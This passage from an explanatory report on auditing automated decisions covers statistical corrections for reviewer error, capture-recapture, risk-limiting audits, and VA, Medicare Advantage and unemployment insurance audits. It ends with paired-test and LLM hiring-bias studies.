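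Auditors can calculate weights only if they know each case's chance of selection. If a manager adds 50 files to the sample because they look suspicious, the reviewers should read them but exclude any errors in those files from the estimate.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

So far we have assumed that the reviewers are always right. In practice they will pass some wrong decisions and reject some right ones, and these mistakes may not cancel out. Two quantities describe the reviewers' accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions they mark as wrong, and specificity is the share of right decisions they mark as right.

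Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical tests with the same problem. It is

E = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

where E is the corrected error rate, q is the rate that the reviewers observed, Se is their sensitivity and Sp is their specificity. Suppose they mark 8 per cent of the sample as wrong, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. Then

E = (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.77 ≈ 0.065

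or 6.5 per cent. It helps to check this with 1,000 decisions, of which 65 are wrong. The reviewers catch 80 per cent of those, or 52. They also wrongly reject 3 per cent of the 935 right decisions, or 28. Together these make the 80 cases that they marked. More than a third of the "errors" in their report are therefore correct decisions, even though the reviewers are right about 97 per cent of the correct decisions they see.

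The correction adjusts the total but does not identify which 28 cases the reviewers got wrong, so an agency that wants to change individual decisions still has to review all 80 again.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that some combinations of figures are impossible. If specificity were 0.90, the reviewers would mark 10 per cent of correct decisions as wrong, so an observed error rate of 8 per cent could hardly occur, and the formula would give a negative estimate. An auditor who gets a negative estimate has misjudged the reviewers' accuracy, tested them on unrepresentative cases or drawn an unlucky sample.

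The agency could measure sensitivity and specificity by giving reviewers seeded cases (invented cases with known answers) or by asking a more thorough panel to re-examine a sample of their work. Seeded cases are cheap, but the people who write them tend to make the answer clear, so reviewers who do well on them may do worse on a real file with three contradictory letters from a landlord. Reviewers may also be better at spotting wrongful denials than wrongful grants, in which case the auditors should correct the error estimate for each stratum separately.

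Measuring the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity adds uncertainty to the estimated error rate. If both are known exactly, the 6.5 per cent estimate from 400 cases has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If the auditors estimate them from 100 wrong and 100 right decisions, the margin grows to 5.4 points. Nearly all of the increase comes from specificity, because most decisions are right and a small error in specificity therefore affects many cases. Testing the reviewers on 1,000 right decisions instead of 100 would reduce the margin to 3.7 points.

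Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in East Africa in which 5.3 per cent of 225 pregnant participants had a positive rapid test for HIV. The correction reduced this to 2.4 per cent, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, larger than the estimate. The researchers who validated the test had checked its specificity on only 32 people.

### When reviewers disagree

Double review, in which two people decide the same case separately, gives some idea of how reliable the reviewers are. Suppose both read all 400 files. One marks 32 decisions as wrong and the other marks 30, but only 20 decisions are on both lists. The reviewers agree in 378 cases, or 94.5 per cent, but this rate is high because most decisions are easy to approve. They disagree about 22 of the 42 decisions that at least one of them thought wrong.

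Reviewers should record their answers before discussing them, because the junior one may otherwise defer to the senior one. A third reviewer can then find out why the two disagreed in the 22 disputed cases. If one reviewer overlooked a payslip, the third can settle the matter. If the file does not establish whether the claimant lived alone, somebody has to ask her. If both reviewers read the file correctly but interpret the rule differently, a majority vote would produce an answer but hide that the rule is unclear.

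The auditors would do better to report those cases separately. If all 22 disputes were of this kind, they could say that 5 per cent of the decisions were wrong under any reading and that up to 10.5 per cent were wrong under at least one reviewer's reading. The agency could then ask whoever writes the rules to clarify them. Counting only undisputed errors, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals did, gives the lower figure without showing how many cases depend on how the rules are read.

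Agreement does not prove that the reviewers are right, since two people with the same training may overlook the same mistake. A second reviewer from outside the agency provides a better check. In the BTQ system, national reviewers re-examine a random half of the minimum quarterly sample of appeal hearings that a state has already reviewed. Reading every case twice is expensive, and a random part of the sample is usually enough to show whether the reviewers have a problem.

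### Estimating the total from two lists of errors

Some agencies have no random sample but have two incomplete lists of errors. Suppose the invented agency also runs a small transport allowance, with 3,000 decisions a year. Managers audit some files and find 60 wrong decisions. Complaints reveal 40, and 8 decisions are on both lists.

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to count animals in the wild. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks. The same reasoning works here. The audit found 8 of the 40 errors that people complained about, or 20 per cent. If it also found 20 per cent of all errors, then its 60 are a fifth of the total:

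N = 60 × 40 / 8 = 300

The two lists contain 92 different errors between them, so the estimate implies that both missed another 208. The estimate is very rough because only 8 errors appear on both lists. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which estimates how many infections two reporting systems missed, uses the statistician Douglas Chapman's version of the formula, which reduces bias in small samples. For the transport allowance, Chapman's formula gives 277 errors in total, with a 95 per cent interval from 136 to 417.

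According to *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, the method requires that both lists cover the same fixed group, that researchers can reliably match cases between them, that the lists are independent, and that every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list. The last two requirements are harder to meet than the first two.

The managers may have chosen files to audit because somebody had complained about them, which would increase the overlap. If it were 20 instead of 8, the formula would give 120 errors, whatever the true number. If staff instead remove a file from the audit pool once they have settled a complaint about it, the overlap might be 4 and the estimate 600. In general, the estimate is too low when being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other, and too high when it makes it less likely.

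Lists can be dependent even if neither influences the other, because some errors are easier to see. Suppose there are 600 errors, of which 100 are glaring and 500 obscure. The audit catches 25 of the glaring ones and 35 of the obscure ones, while complaints reveal 30 and 10. If the two lists are independent within each group, about 7.5 glaring errors (25 × 30 / 100) and 0.7 obscure ones (35 × 10 / 500) should appear on both. The audit total is then 60, the complaints total is 40, and the overlap is about 8, so the formula gives roughly 300 errors (60 × 40 / 8), half the true number. Underestimation seems more likely than overestimation for benefit decisions, since both claimants and managers notice a missing zero before they notice a misapplied exception.

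An auditor can't tell from the counts alone whether this has happened. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using a third list to help test for dependence, but that list may also be related to the other two.

A better solution is to make the audit a random sample. Suppose the 60 errors came from 600 files that the auditors drew at random from the 3,000. The auditors then know that they checked 20 per cent of the decisions and don't have to infer that share from the overlap. They should draw the files after the complaint period closes, so that no claimant complains because she heard that her file was selected. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used this design in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*. They already had reports of patients whose breast cancer had returned, and added a random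 sample of 200 patients from a registry, whose medical records experts checked.

Their basic formula counts the errors known from complaints in full and scales up only those that the audit alone found:

N = 40 + 52 / 0.20 = 300

The estimate is the same, but the margin is now 63 errors either way, compared with about 140 under Chapman's formula. Most of the improvement comes from the random sample, which alone would have given a margin of about 64. The complaint list adds little because it contains so few of the errors. If complaints had revealed half of them, the combined margin would have been 48.

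Ge and colleagues also correct for mistakes on the existing list. This is useful because an agency may uphold a complaint about a correct decision, just as insurers sometimes concede appeals they could have won. Suppose the agency upheld 50 complaints, 10 of the disputed decisions are in the random sample, and the auditors agree that 8 of those 10 were wrong. They would then count 80 per cent of the 50, or 40, as errors and again estimate 300 errors in all.

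### When to stop sampling

The confidence intervals above assume that the auditors chose the number of cases in advance. If they recalculate the interval after every case and stop as soon as it looks good, they may be stopping on a lucky result, so they can no longer be 95 per cent confident in the interval. Election officials use a method that avoids this problem.

In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that they will stop before a full count when the reported result is wrong. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes a simple version with a risk limit of 10 per cent.

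Suppose a candidate reportedly won 60 per cent of the vote. The officials start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 1.18 for each ballot for the winner and by 0.82 for each ballot for anyone else. They stop and confirm the result if the score rises above 9.9, and count every ballot if it falls below 0.011. Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner would be enough to confirm the result. On average the officials would need 120 ballots if the winner's true share was 60 per cent, but 3,860 if it was 52 per cent. The total number of votes hardly affects how many ballots they need. Lindeman and Stark calculated that about 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California, where voters cast 13.7 million.

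The invented agency could test a claim that fewer than 5 per cent of its uncontested decisions are wrong. If it expects a true rate of about 2 per cent, the auditors can start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, for each correct decision and by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, for each error. They accept the claim when the score reaches 10. If the true rate is 5 per cent or more, the score has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10. Acceptance takes 75 correct decisions in a row, and each error adds about 30 cases. With a true rate of 2 per cent, the auditors would need about 190 cases on average.

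If the agency wants to know the error rate itself, and not only whether it is below 5 per cent, the auditor can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that the auditor updates after each case. In a 95 per cent confidence sequence, there is a 95 per cent chance that every interval contains the true rate, so the auditor can check the results at any time and either stop or continue. *RiLACS* (2021) applies confidence sequences to election audits.

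*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends risk-limiting audits to company accounts, where mistakes in large transactions matter more than mistakes in small ones. The auditor keeps sampling until she knows the misstated share of the money to within a chosen margin, and can use a machine's predictions to decide which transactions to check first. A benefits agency could also weight its decisions by the amount at stake, but it would then rarely check a $60 decision, even when $60 is a lot of money to the person affected.

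Auditing automated decisions differs from auditing elections in several ways. A paper ballot is what election officials need to count, and they assume each has one correct reading under rules settled beforehand. A benefits file is only evidence about someone's life, and it may be wrong or incomplete. Election officials can also compare their list of ballots with the reported number of votes, whereas an agency may have no reliable count of the people its software turned away.

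A full count is feasible in an election, but rechecking all 190,000 decisions at an hour each would take more than a hundred people a full year. If the agency will not do that when the evidence is bad, the audit can still indicate a high error rate, but it cannot guarantee that wrong decisions will be corrected.

Officials can also stop early because misread ballots do no harm unless they change the winner. Each wrong benefit decision affects somebody, whatever the overall error rate. Benefit decisions also have no natural threshold equivalent to winning an election, so the agency or its overseer has to choose one. If the true error rate were 2 per cent, the agency would probably pass its 5 per cent test after about 190 cases. It would still have made 3,800 wrong decisions, and the auditors would have identified about four of them.

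## What audits of random samples have found

The inspector general's office at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has twice audited random samples of decisions that software made without human involvement. The more recent audit covered Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a monthly payment to the families of veterans who died from an injury or illness connected to their military service.

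### Survivor benefits

The VA began automating these decisions in phases in May 2020. Its software scans documents such as the application and the death certificate, extracts data and applies fixed rules. If a claim satisfies all the rules, the software grants it, authorises the payment and writes the letter. Otherwise it passes the claim to staff, so it never refuses a claim itself.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 claims granted by software from September 2023 to August 2024. The auditors reviewed two random samples of 80 grants each. They sampled deaths that hypertension (high blood pressure) had caused or contributed to separately from all other deaths, because early tests had suggested more mistakes in the hypertension cases.

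Nine of the 160 grants had payment errors. The software had granted benefits for deaths unrelated to military service, failed to verify that a claimant was eligible, chosen the wrong start date or left out extra money for a caregiver.

After weighting, the auditors' best estimate was that 418 grants, or about 5 per cent, had such an error, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 124 to 713. Because they had found so few errors, they reported only a cautious minimum of about 190 grants, or 2 per cent. They also reported only a minimum for the money, $2.7 million, although their best estimate was $6.7 million. Quoting 2 per cent as the error rate, without "at least", understates the best estimate by more than half.

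The auditors also estimated that at least 8,000 of the 8,100 grants had a legal or procedural defect. Federal law requires the VA to summarise the evidence it considered and to tell claimants which findings went in their favour. All 160 sampled decisions described the evidence inadequately, most by listing only the death certificate, and 145 of the letters omitted the favourable findings. The auditors included lesser faults in their count, such as an internal sheet with its entries in the wrong order.

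In the audit covered by WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026), a local radio station's story, the software had granted the benefit to everyone, and the auditors found that the evidence supported most of those grants. They found at least one defect in 98 per cent of the grants, counting defects whether or not they affected the payment. The story gives the mistaken impression that the software decided nearly every claim wrongly.

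Some of the defects could still hurt people later. A favourable finding binds the VA in future decisions unless it was clearly and unmistakably wrong. If the VA accepts that a woman was married to a veteran but never tells her so, she may not know that she can rely on that finding if an official questions her marriage years later. The auditors' total of 8,000 also includes faults that will hardly matter to her, such as the order of entries on an internal sheet.

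Appeals would have revealed almost none of these errors. A widow who has just been granted a monthly payment will not appeal over a missing list of evidence in her letter, and she has even less reason to appeal if the VA should not have paid her at all. Survivors whom the software underpaid had a reason to appeal, but they would first have had to notice that a payment had started too late or that they qualified for caregiver money.

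### Why the VA's own reviewers missed the defects

The VA's quality reviewers already checked automated grants, but with a shorter checklist than they used for staff decisions. For staff decisions, they checked whether the evidence summary was complete and whether the employee had developed and researched the claim properly. For automated ones, they mainly checked whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its programmed requirements and reached the right outcome. They did not check the letters for favourable findings. Software that followed its requirements perfectly would pass even if those requirements left out something the law demands.

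VA officials defended the difference by saying that the longer checklist is meant to detect variation between employees, which does not exist when software applies the same requirements every time. This is a good reason to check fewer automated decisions for carelessness, but not to skip the comparison with the law. If a letter template omits the favourable findings, every letter omits them, and a reviewer could discover this by comparing a few letters with the statute.

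An analyst had noticed part of the problem in April 2020 and reported that the decisions listed only the death certificate. Officials closed the report the same month because they thought that the decision and the letter together listed enough to satisfy the law. The grants that the auditors sampled three to four years later still had the defect.

The VA only partly accepted the audit's first recommendation, which was to make automated decisions and letters comply with the law. It maintained that the decisions already met all legal requirements, and it expressed "significant concerns" about how the auditors had determined that hypertension claims were more prone to error. The auditors replied that they had not determined this. They had oversampled hypertension cases to test a suspicion, then weighted the results so that these cases, which were half of the sample but only about 12 per cent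 of the grants, did not distort the total. They added that the VA had seen the method at the start without objecting, and that its own quality staff had agreed that the errors they found were errors.

The auditors' reply answers the objection to the sampling. But the VA also asked how the two groups compared, which was reasonable because the answer could help it improve the rules for hypertension. The published totals imply that five of the nine payment errors were among the hypertension cases and four were among the others. Those are error rates of 6 and 5 per cent, so the audit gives little support to the original suspicion, though with only 80 cases in each group it can't rule that suspicion out.

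The auditors checked another 20 automated decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar defects. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's website, they closed the recommendation to revise the checklist in July 2026, but the first recommendation remained open. The VA had set a deadline of 31 October 2026 to meet it.

Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported that the investigators found no inaccurate denials, but they could not have found any because they drew their sample only from granted claims. To learn whether the VA wrongly refuses survivors, auditors would have to sample the claims that the software passed to staff and staff then denied. The same sample could show how many eligible families waited longer because the software failed to recognise a valid claim.

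### Burial benefits

The earlier audit did find people who had not received money they were owed. The VA makes one-off payments towards a veteran's burial, the plot and the transport of the body, and since April 2020 it has used software to decide many claims for them. A law that took effect in January 2023 entitled many more families to transport costs. The software cannot read a funeral bill, so it should have passed every transport claim to staff. But nobody updated its rules in time, so it denied some of these claims and ignored others.

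The VA Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits Being Incorrectly Processed* (2025) describes a random sample of 150 claims that the software completed between January 2023 and March 2024, each with a funeral bill on file. The report's error categories overlap.

| Finding | Claims in the sample | Estimated share of claims |
|---|---|---|
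| At least one error of any kind | 124 | 83% |
| Transport wrongly denied, but VA later corrected it | 48 | 32% |
| Transport never paid despite supporting evidence | 16 | 11% |
| No decision on transport in the letter | 57 | 38% |
| Claimant underpaid, for transport or another benefit | 24 | 16% |

The error rate depends on what the auditor wants to know. The VA still owed money to 16 per cent of claimants, a debt the auditors estimated at $1.9 million. The software may have initially got the transport payment wrong in as many as 43 per cent of cases, including the 48 corrected cases. The 83 per cent figure also includes cases in which the only fault was that the letter did not mention transport. In many of these, the claimant had said there was no transport cost to repay.

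A missing sentence in a letter can also conceal an underpayment. One veteran's child left the transport question blank but enclosed a bill showing that transport had cost $495. The software paid the burial allowance but neither paid nor refused the transport cost. The claimant had no refusal to appeal and might reasonably have assumed that the VA had paid everything it owed. The VA paid the $495 in January 2025, after the auditors pointed out the error.

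In this case the VA's own quality team had found the problem early. Its report for March 2023 covered 45 claims and recorded errors in nine. A fault this common is almost certain to appear even in such a small random sample. If one claim in five is wrong, the chance that 45 randomly chosen claims are all correct is 0.8^45, or about 1 in 23,000.

The VA changed the software's rules in August 2023 and identified about 5,600 claims that the software might have wrongly denied. Staff finished rechecking them in February 2024. Officials could use the VA's records to find people whom a faulty rule might have harmed, which was not possible with Colorado's benefits system. The quality team reported in October 2022, and again a year later, that decisions were missing from the letters, but by December 2024 the VA had still not changed the software to fix this.

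The auditors and the VA disagreed about another group, an estimated 900 claims in which the claimant had ticked "no" when asked about responsibility for transport costs but had enclosed a bill showing such costs. One part of the VA's manual allowed staff to treat the bill as a claim, and another told them to deny it. Managers and staff at the office that handles these claims also gave the auditors conflicting answers about what they would do.

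The auditors counted these cases as errors, but the VA refused to. About $476,000 depended on whether they were errors. In December 2024, the VA told its offices that a bill could count as a claim after all, but it maintained that its earlier decisions had been right under the policy at the time. The software could not detect the contradiction in the manual because it accepted whatever the claimant had ticked and never read the bill.

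This audit could detect only some wrongful grants. The auditors dropped claims from people who were not eligible for any benefit, along with claims that staff had completed. If the software had paid a burial allowance to somebody with no right to one, that payment would not have appeared in the results. The audit could detect wrongful denials, whereas the survivor audit could detect only wrongful grants.

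### One week of Medicare Advantage denials

Appeal records barely narrow down the error rate for prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage. In 2019, according to KFF, people appealed 7.5 per cent of denials, and insurers overturned more than 80 per cent of the denials appealed. Those figures are consistent with an error rate anywhere between 6 and 99 per cent of all denials.

A random sample from one week of that year narrowed the range to between 9 and 19 per cent. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which covered nearly 80 per cent of members. The auditors listed every denial the insurers issued from 1 to 7 June 2019 and drew 250 denials of prior authorization at random, of which 247 were suitable for the study. They estimated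 that 13.3 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That was about 1,600 requests that week, or nearly 85,000 in a year if every week was the same.

The audit covered all denials and did not separate those made by software from those made by people. In one case, the insurer refused a walker costing about $112 to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome. The insurer's criteria allowed only one walking aid every five years, and the patient already had a cane. Medicare's rules contained no such limit, and the auditors' doctors thought the patient could not walk safely with only a cane.

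Experts in Medicare's coverage rules first checked each file. If the case depended on whether the care was necessary, a doctor then judged that. The denial normally counted as correct if the doctor thought the care was unnecessary, but it could count as an error only if two more doctors agreed that the care was necessary. This rule probably caused the audit to miss some borderline errors. The files may also have been incomplete, since the auditors relied on the insurers to supply them.

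The auditors estimated how often insurers refused care that traditional Medicare would probably have covered, but some of the 13 per cent may not have been violations by the insurer. Insurers could use their own medical criteria as long as these were no more restrictive than Medicare's. The agency that runs Medicare had not explained clearly what that meant, so the auditors could not say whether it would have allowed some of these denials.

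### What the sample adds to the appeal figures

The 13 per cent and 80 per cent figures measure different things. The first is the share of all denials in which outside reviewers found that the request met Medicare's rules, and the second is the share of appealed denials that insurers reversed, for whatever reason. They differ partly because people appeal selectively, and partly because insurers and reviewers applied different standards, sometimes to different evidence.

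If we ignore the difference in standards, at least 6 per cent of all denials were wrong and overturned on appeal (0.075 × 0.80). That leaves about 7 of the 13 percentage points for the denials that nobody appealed. About 8 per cent of those would be wrong, a tenth of the rate among appealed denials.

The sample suggests that this exaggerates the effect of selection. Only 2.8 per cent of the denials were reversed within three months and concerned a request that met Medicare's rules. If 6 per cent of all denials were successfully appealed, the auditors' reviewers would presumably have turned down at least half of those requests too. In some of those cases the doctor may have sent new records with the appeal, and in others the insurer may have found it easier to give in. The comparison is rough, because the appeal figures cover every insurer for a whole year and the 2.8 per cent has a confidence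 interval from 1.4 to 5.7.

Applying the reviewers' standard to both appealed and unappealed denials is a better way to isolate the effect of selection. The auditors described all 30 sampled denials in which they thought the request met the rules. Patients or their doctors had appealed 7, and the insurers had reversed all 7. The insurers had reversed another 2 after a doctor or other provider contacted them. The remaining 21 denials still stood three months later, when the auditors asked for the files.

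If people appealed 7.5 per cent of the 247 sampled denials, they filed about 18 or 19 appeals. On that assumption, the denial was wrong in roughly 38 per cent of the appealed cases (7 of 18.5) and 10 per cent of the unappealed ones (23 of 228.5). People were therefore more likely to appeal a wrong denial than a correct one, and the error rate was about four times as high among appealed denials as among unappealed ones. These estimates are rough because they combine unweighted counts from a small sample with an appeal rate from another source.

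People appealed 7 of the same 30 wrongful denials, or about a quarter. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 12 to 41 per cent, but it is far higher than the 1.5 per cent of negligently injured patients in New York who filed malpractice claims. Nobody appealed the four denials of equipment, which were for the walker, a wheelchair, a hospital bed and a lift for moving a patient in and out of bed.

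### A programming fault behind one denied payment

The auditors also sampled 250 cases in which an insurer had refused to pay for care the patient had already received. They estimated that 18 per cent of these denials were wrong under both Medicare's coverage rules and the insurer's own billing rules, with an interval from 12 to 27 per cent. Some of these errors came from software.

In one case, an insurer refused to pay $108 for physical therapy after a stroke. When a provider had more than one taxpayer number, the insurer's staff were supposed to examine the claim and pick the right one, but a programming fault kept these claims from reaching them. The software instead picked the wrong number and treated the provider as outside the insurer's network.

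The insurer discovered the fault only when the auditors asked for the file, and then found that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. The provider could have disputed the denial, but $108 may not have been worth the time. A random sample gives small claims like this the same chance of selection as any other claim in their group.

It will not do so unless someone asks why the decision was wrong. If the insurer had treated the case as an isolated mistake, it would have paid only that one $108 bill, and the auditors would still have recorded one error in their sample.

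### Denied Claims Accuracy in unemployment insurance

The VA and Medicare Advantage audits were one-off projects, but US unemployment insurance has a standing audit of denials, appealed or not. This audit, Denied Claims Accuracy, is part of the Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM) programme.

States sample three types of denial: "monetary" (the claimant earned too little), "separation" (how the job ended) and "nonseparation" (continuing eligibility). *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, a government filing about the programme, restricts the samples to formal, documented decisions. The samples therefore exclude workers who give up halfway through an online application and those whose claims the state never decides.

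The results distinguish wrongful denials from correct denials that involved some other mistake. The U.S. Department of Labor illustrates this with invented figures in a specimen report for a fictional state, "ZZ". Investigators find errors in 40.7 per cent of nonseparation denials, but only 14.0 per cent of the denials are improper. In the other 26.7 per cent, the state made a mistake but was right to refuse the claim. The VA's survivor audit would have been much harder to misread if its results had been reported this way.

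Such reports also give a margin of error, which is large because the samples are small. A later specimen report from the U.S. Department of Labor gives an improper denial rate of 11.6 per cent for monetary denials, plus or minus about 6 points, based on 128 completed cases. A state with results like these could not tell whether a rise from 10 to 14 per cent from one year to the next was real. It could combine several years of samples to narrow the margin, as long as its rules and software had not changed much over that period.

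The samples can help a state find the causes of errors as well as count them. *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide from the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights advocacy group, explains how to use the data to see how serious a state's problem is and where in the process it arises. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025) attributes some improper denials to unclear forms and letters. If claimants often misunderstand the same question, the state can rewrite it for everyone, including people who would never have appealed.

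### How much wrongful denials count

States measure wrongful denials in unemployment insurance, but the programme's headline figure, the improper payment rate, excludes them. The U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity* defines this rate as all overpayments plus all underpayments, and Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM) estimates it from its sample of paid claims. Someone wrongly denied benefits receives no payment, so the denial is not counted as an overpayment or an underpayment.

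This is the rate the government reports under federal law and the one that attracts attention. Miller (2026), in *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025*, put it at 14.9 per cent for the 2025 fiscal year, or about $5.6 billion. The specimen reports on denials give percentages of decisions and no dollar amounts, so nobody can simply add the two results.

Comparing the number of cases would also be misleading. Each paid case in BAM covers one week of benefits, whereas a denial over how a job ended can deprive a worker of benefits for every week she was entitled to. Suppose a state wrongly pays one worker for a week and wrongly denies another who would have drawn benefits for 15 weeks. At $400 a week, the state has overpaid $400 and withheld $6,000, but each case counts as one error in its own sample.

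A state can lower its headline improper payment rate by refusing all its doubtful claims, even if most of them are valid and it makes more mistakes as a result. The Bellmon review of disability grants could reward an overcautious judge in the same way. The state's sample of denials would reveal the change, but only to someone who looked at both sets of results.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, also uses two samples. States regularly draw one from households that receive benefits and another from "negative actions", which are decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits. Reviewers of negative actions check whether the state had a valid reason and followed the required procedure, including what it told the household. The resulting "case and procedural error rate" therefore combines families who should have received food aid with families whom the state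 correctly refused but sent a faulty letter. An auditor has to separate the two groups to find out how many families wrongly went without aid.

SNAP bases financial penalties on its sample of households on the programme. A state can owe the federal government money if its payment error rate, which covers overpayments and underpayments to these households, stays too high. As enacted, a 2025 federal law will also generally make states with a rate of 6 per cent or more pay between 5 and 15 per cent of the cost of benefits themselves, starting in the 2028 fiscal year. Overpaying a family by $100 a month adds to the error rate, but wrongly cutting the family off does not.

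## Test cases and randomised comparisons on live systems

Reviewers need the decision-maker's files to sample past decisions, and few employers show theirs to outsiders. Rejected job applicants usually get a short refusal or no reply, and seldom learn whether a person or a program screened them. Outsiders can still test a screening program by sending it test applications. The organisation that runs the program can also give it cases with known answers, or have staff decide a random share of real cases without it.

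### Paired tests

In a paired test, an auditor submits two applications that differ in one feature and compares the results. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to US government economists who looked for racial discrimination in housing in the 1970s. Researchers later applied it to hiring by sending employers matched résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha.

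Suppose an auditor sends 500 pairs of applications to an employer that screens them by software. The applicants in each pair have the same education and experience, but one has a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. The (invented) results are:

| | White-named applicant advances | White-named applicant rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Black-named applicant advances | 140 pairs | 20 pairs |
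| Black-named applicant rejected | 40 pairs | 300 pairs |

The employer rejected 68 per cent of the Black-named applicants and 64 per cent of the white-named ones. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can use a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 440 pairs in which both applicants got the same result. If names made no difference, each of the other 60 pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, so the auditor would expect about 30 each way. The formula is

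(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b is the number of pairs in which the employer rejected only the Black-named applicant, and c is the number in which it rejected only the white-named one. With 40 and 20, this gives 361/60, or about 6.0. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, and a value of 6.0 or more about 1.4 per cent of the time. The gap itself is 4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 to 7.

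The auditor should decide at random which application in each pair to send first, since the employer may fill its interview slots in order of arrival. She should also send some pairs in which both names come from the same group. If the employer offers only one applicant an interview nearly as often in those pairs, then erratic screening explains much of the unequal treatment in the 60 pairs, and only the imbalance between the 40 that favoured one group and the 20 that favoured the other suggests that race played a part.

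### Test accounts and volunteers

Sandvig and his co-authors wanted to adapt this method to online platforms, which may show every user something different. They considered five designs. The most obvious is to read the code, but a program's behaviour also depends on the data it receives. When the discussion site Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers still disagreed about what it did. Another is scraping, in which a script sends a platform thousands of queries and records the answers. This works for public pages, but without random assignment it is hard to tell what caused a difference in the answers.

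Test accounts, or "sock puppets", give the auditor more control. She writes programs that pose as users and makes them alike except for one trait, such as home neighbourhood, so she knows that nothing else distinguishes the accounts. She can also give an account a trait that real people may not want to discuss with a researcher, such as poverty or HIV. But she has to deceive the platform and add false data to it, probably in breach of its terms of service.

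Auditors can avoid the deception by asking volunteers to donate their own results. Volunteers might forward refusal letters, or install a browser extension that copies what a site shows them. Sandvig and colleagues preferred automatic copies to questionnaires because people have poor memories of what they saw online. They also warned that an auditor can't detect discrimination against a group with very few members among the volunteers.

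Like appeals, donated letters can't be used to estimate an error rate, since people who send in a refusal probably suspect it is wrong. But if 20 of 100 letters give the same odd reason, the auditor has good grounds to look for a faulty rule.

The design that Sandvig and colleagues liked best was to pay people to carry out set tasks on a platform and hand over the results. In 2014 they thought that American computer-crime law might well catch a script but would probably leave a paid human alone, a distinction they found absurd. (The US Supreme Court has since narrowed that law.)

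Outside tests can uncover decisions that the affected people know nothing about. A woman who is never shown a job advert, for example, receives no refusal that she could appeal. The research group Upturn, which produced *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions* (Rieke, Robinson and Bogen), found in separate work that Facebook could skew the delivery of job and housing adverts by race and gender even when the advertiser had chosen a broad audience.

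### Audits of hiring tools

Sending fictitious applications to real employers tests the whole hiring process, so a tester who gets no reply can't tell whether software or a recruiter rejected the application. Research assistants for *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) sent 36,880 fictitious applications to 9,220 job adverts in 2016 and 2017.

Hiring software may judge applicants on something other than a résumé. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines a vendor whose software decided whether to recommend applicants based on how they played computer games designed to measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. A tester would have to play the games convincingly many times.

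Large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that can screen résumés are much easier to test, because anyone can send them thousands of applications. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told 14 models to act as hiring managers. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States and created 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. For each candidate, the model had to say yes or no to offering a phone interview.

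GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in an earlier experiment on human-run hiring at 108 large American firms. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine of them significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

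An audit with 500 pairs could easily have missed the bias in GPT-3.5-turbo. It would have found about 20 pairs that differed in one direction and 9 that differed in the other. McNemar's formula gives 3.4 for those counts, below the usual threshold of 3.84 for statistical significance.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and chose their main test before collecting data. The models rated applicants one at a time, accepted or refused them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The rates at which the models shortlisted job applicants with Black and white names differed by at most about half a percentage point.

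These results may be compatible. Both audits included Qwen3.5-397B, for which Gao and colleagues found a gap of 1 point in favour of Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran pooled five models, so a gap in one of them could have disappeared in the average. They also used different applications, and only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision.

Neither audit tested a product that employers buy. A vendor may add its own instructions, filters and cut-off scores to a language model, and any of these could create or remove a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran caution that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests.

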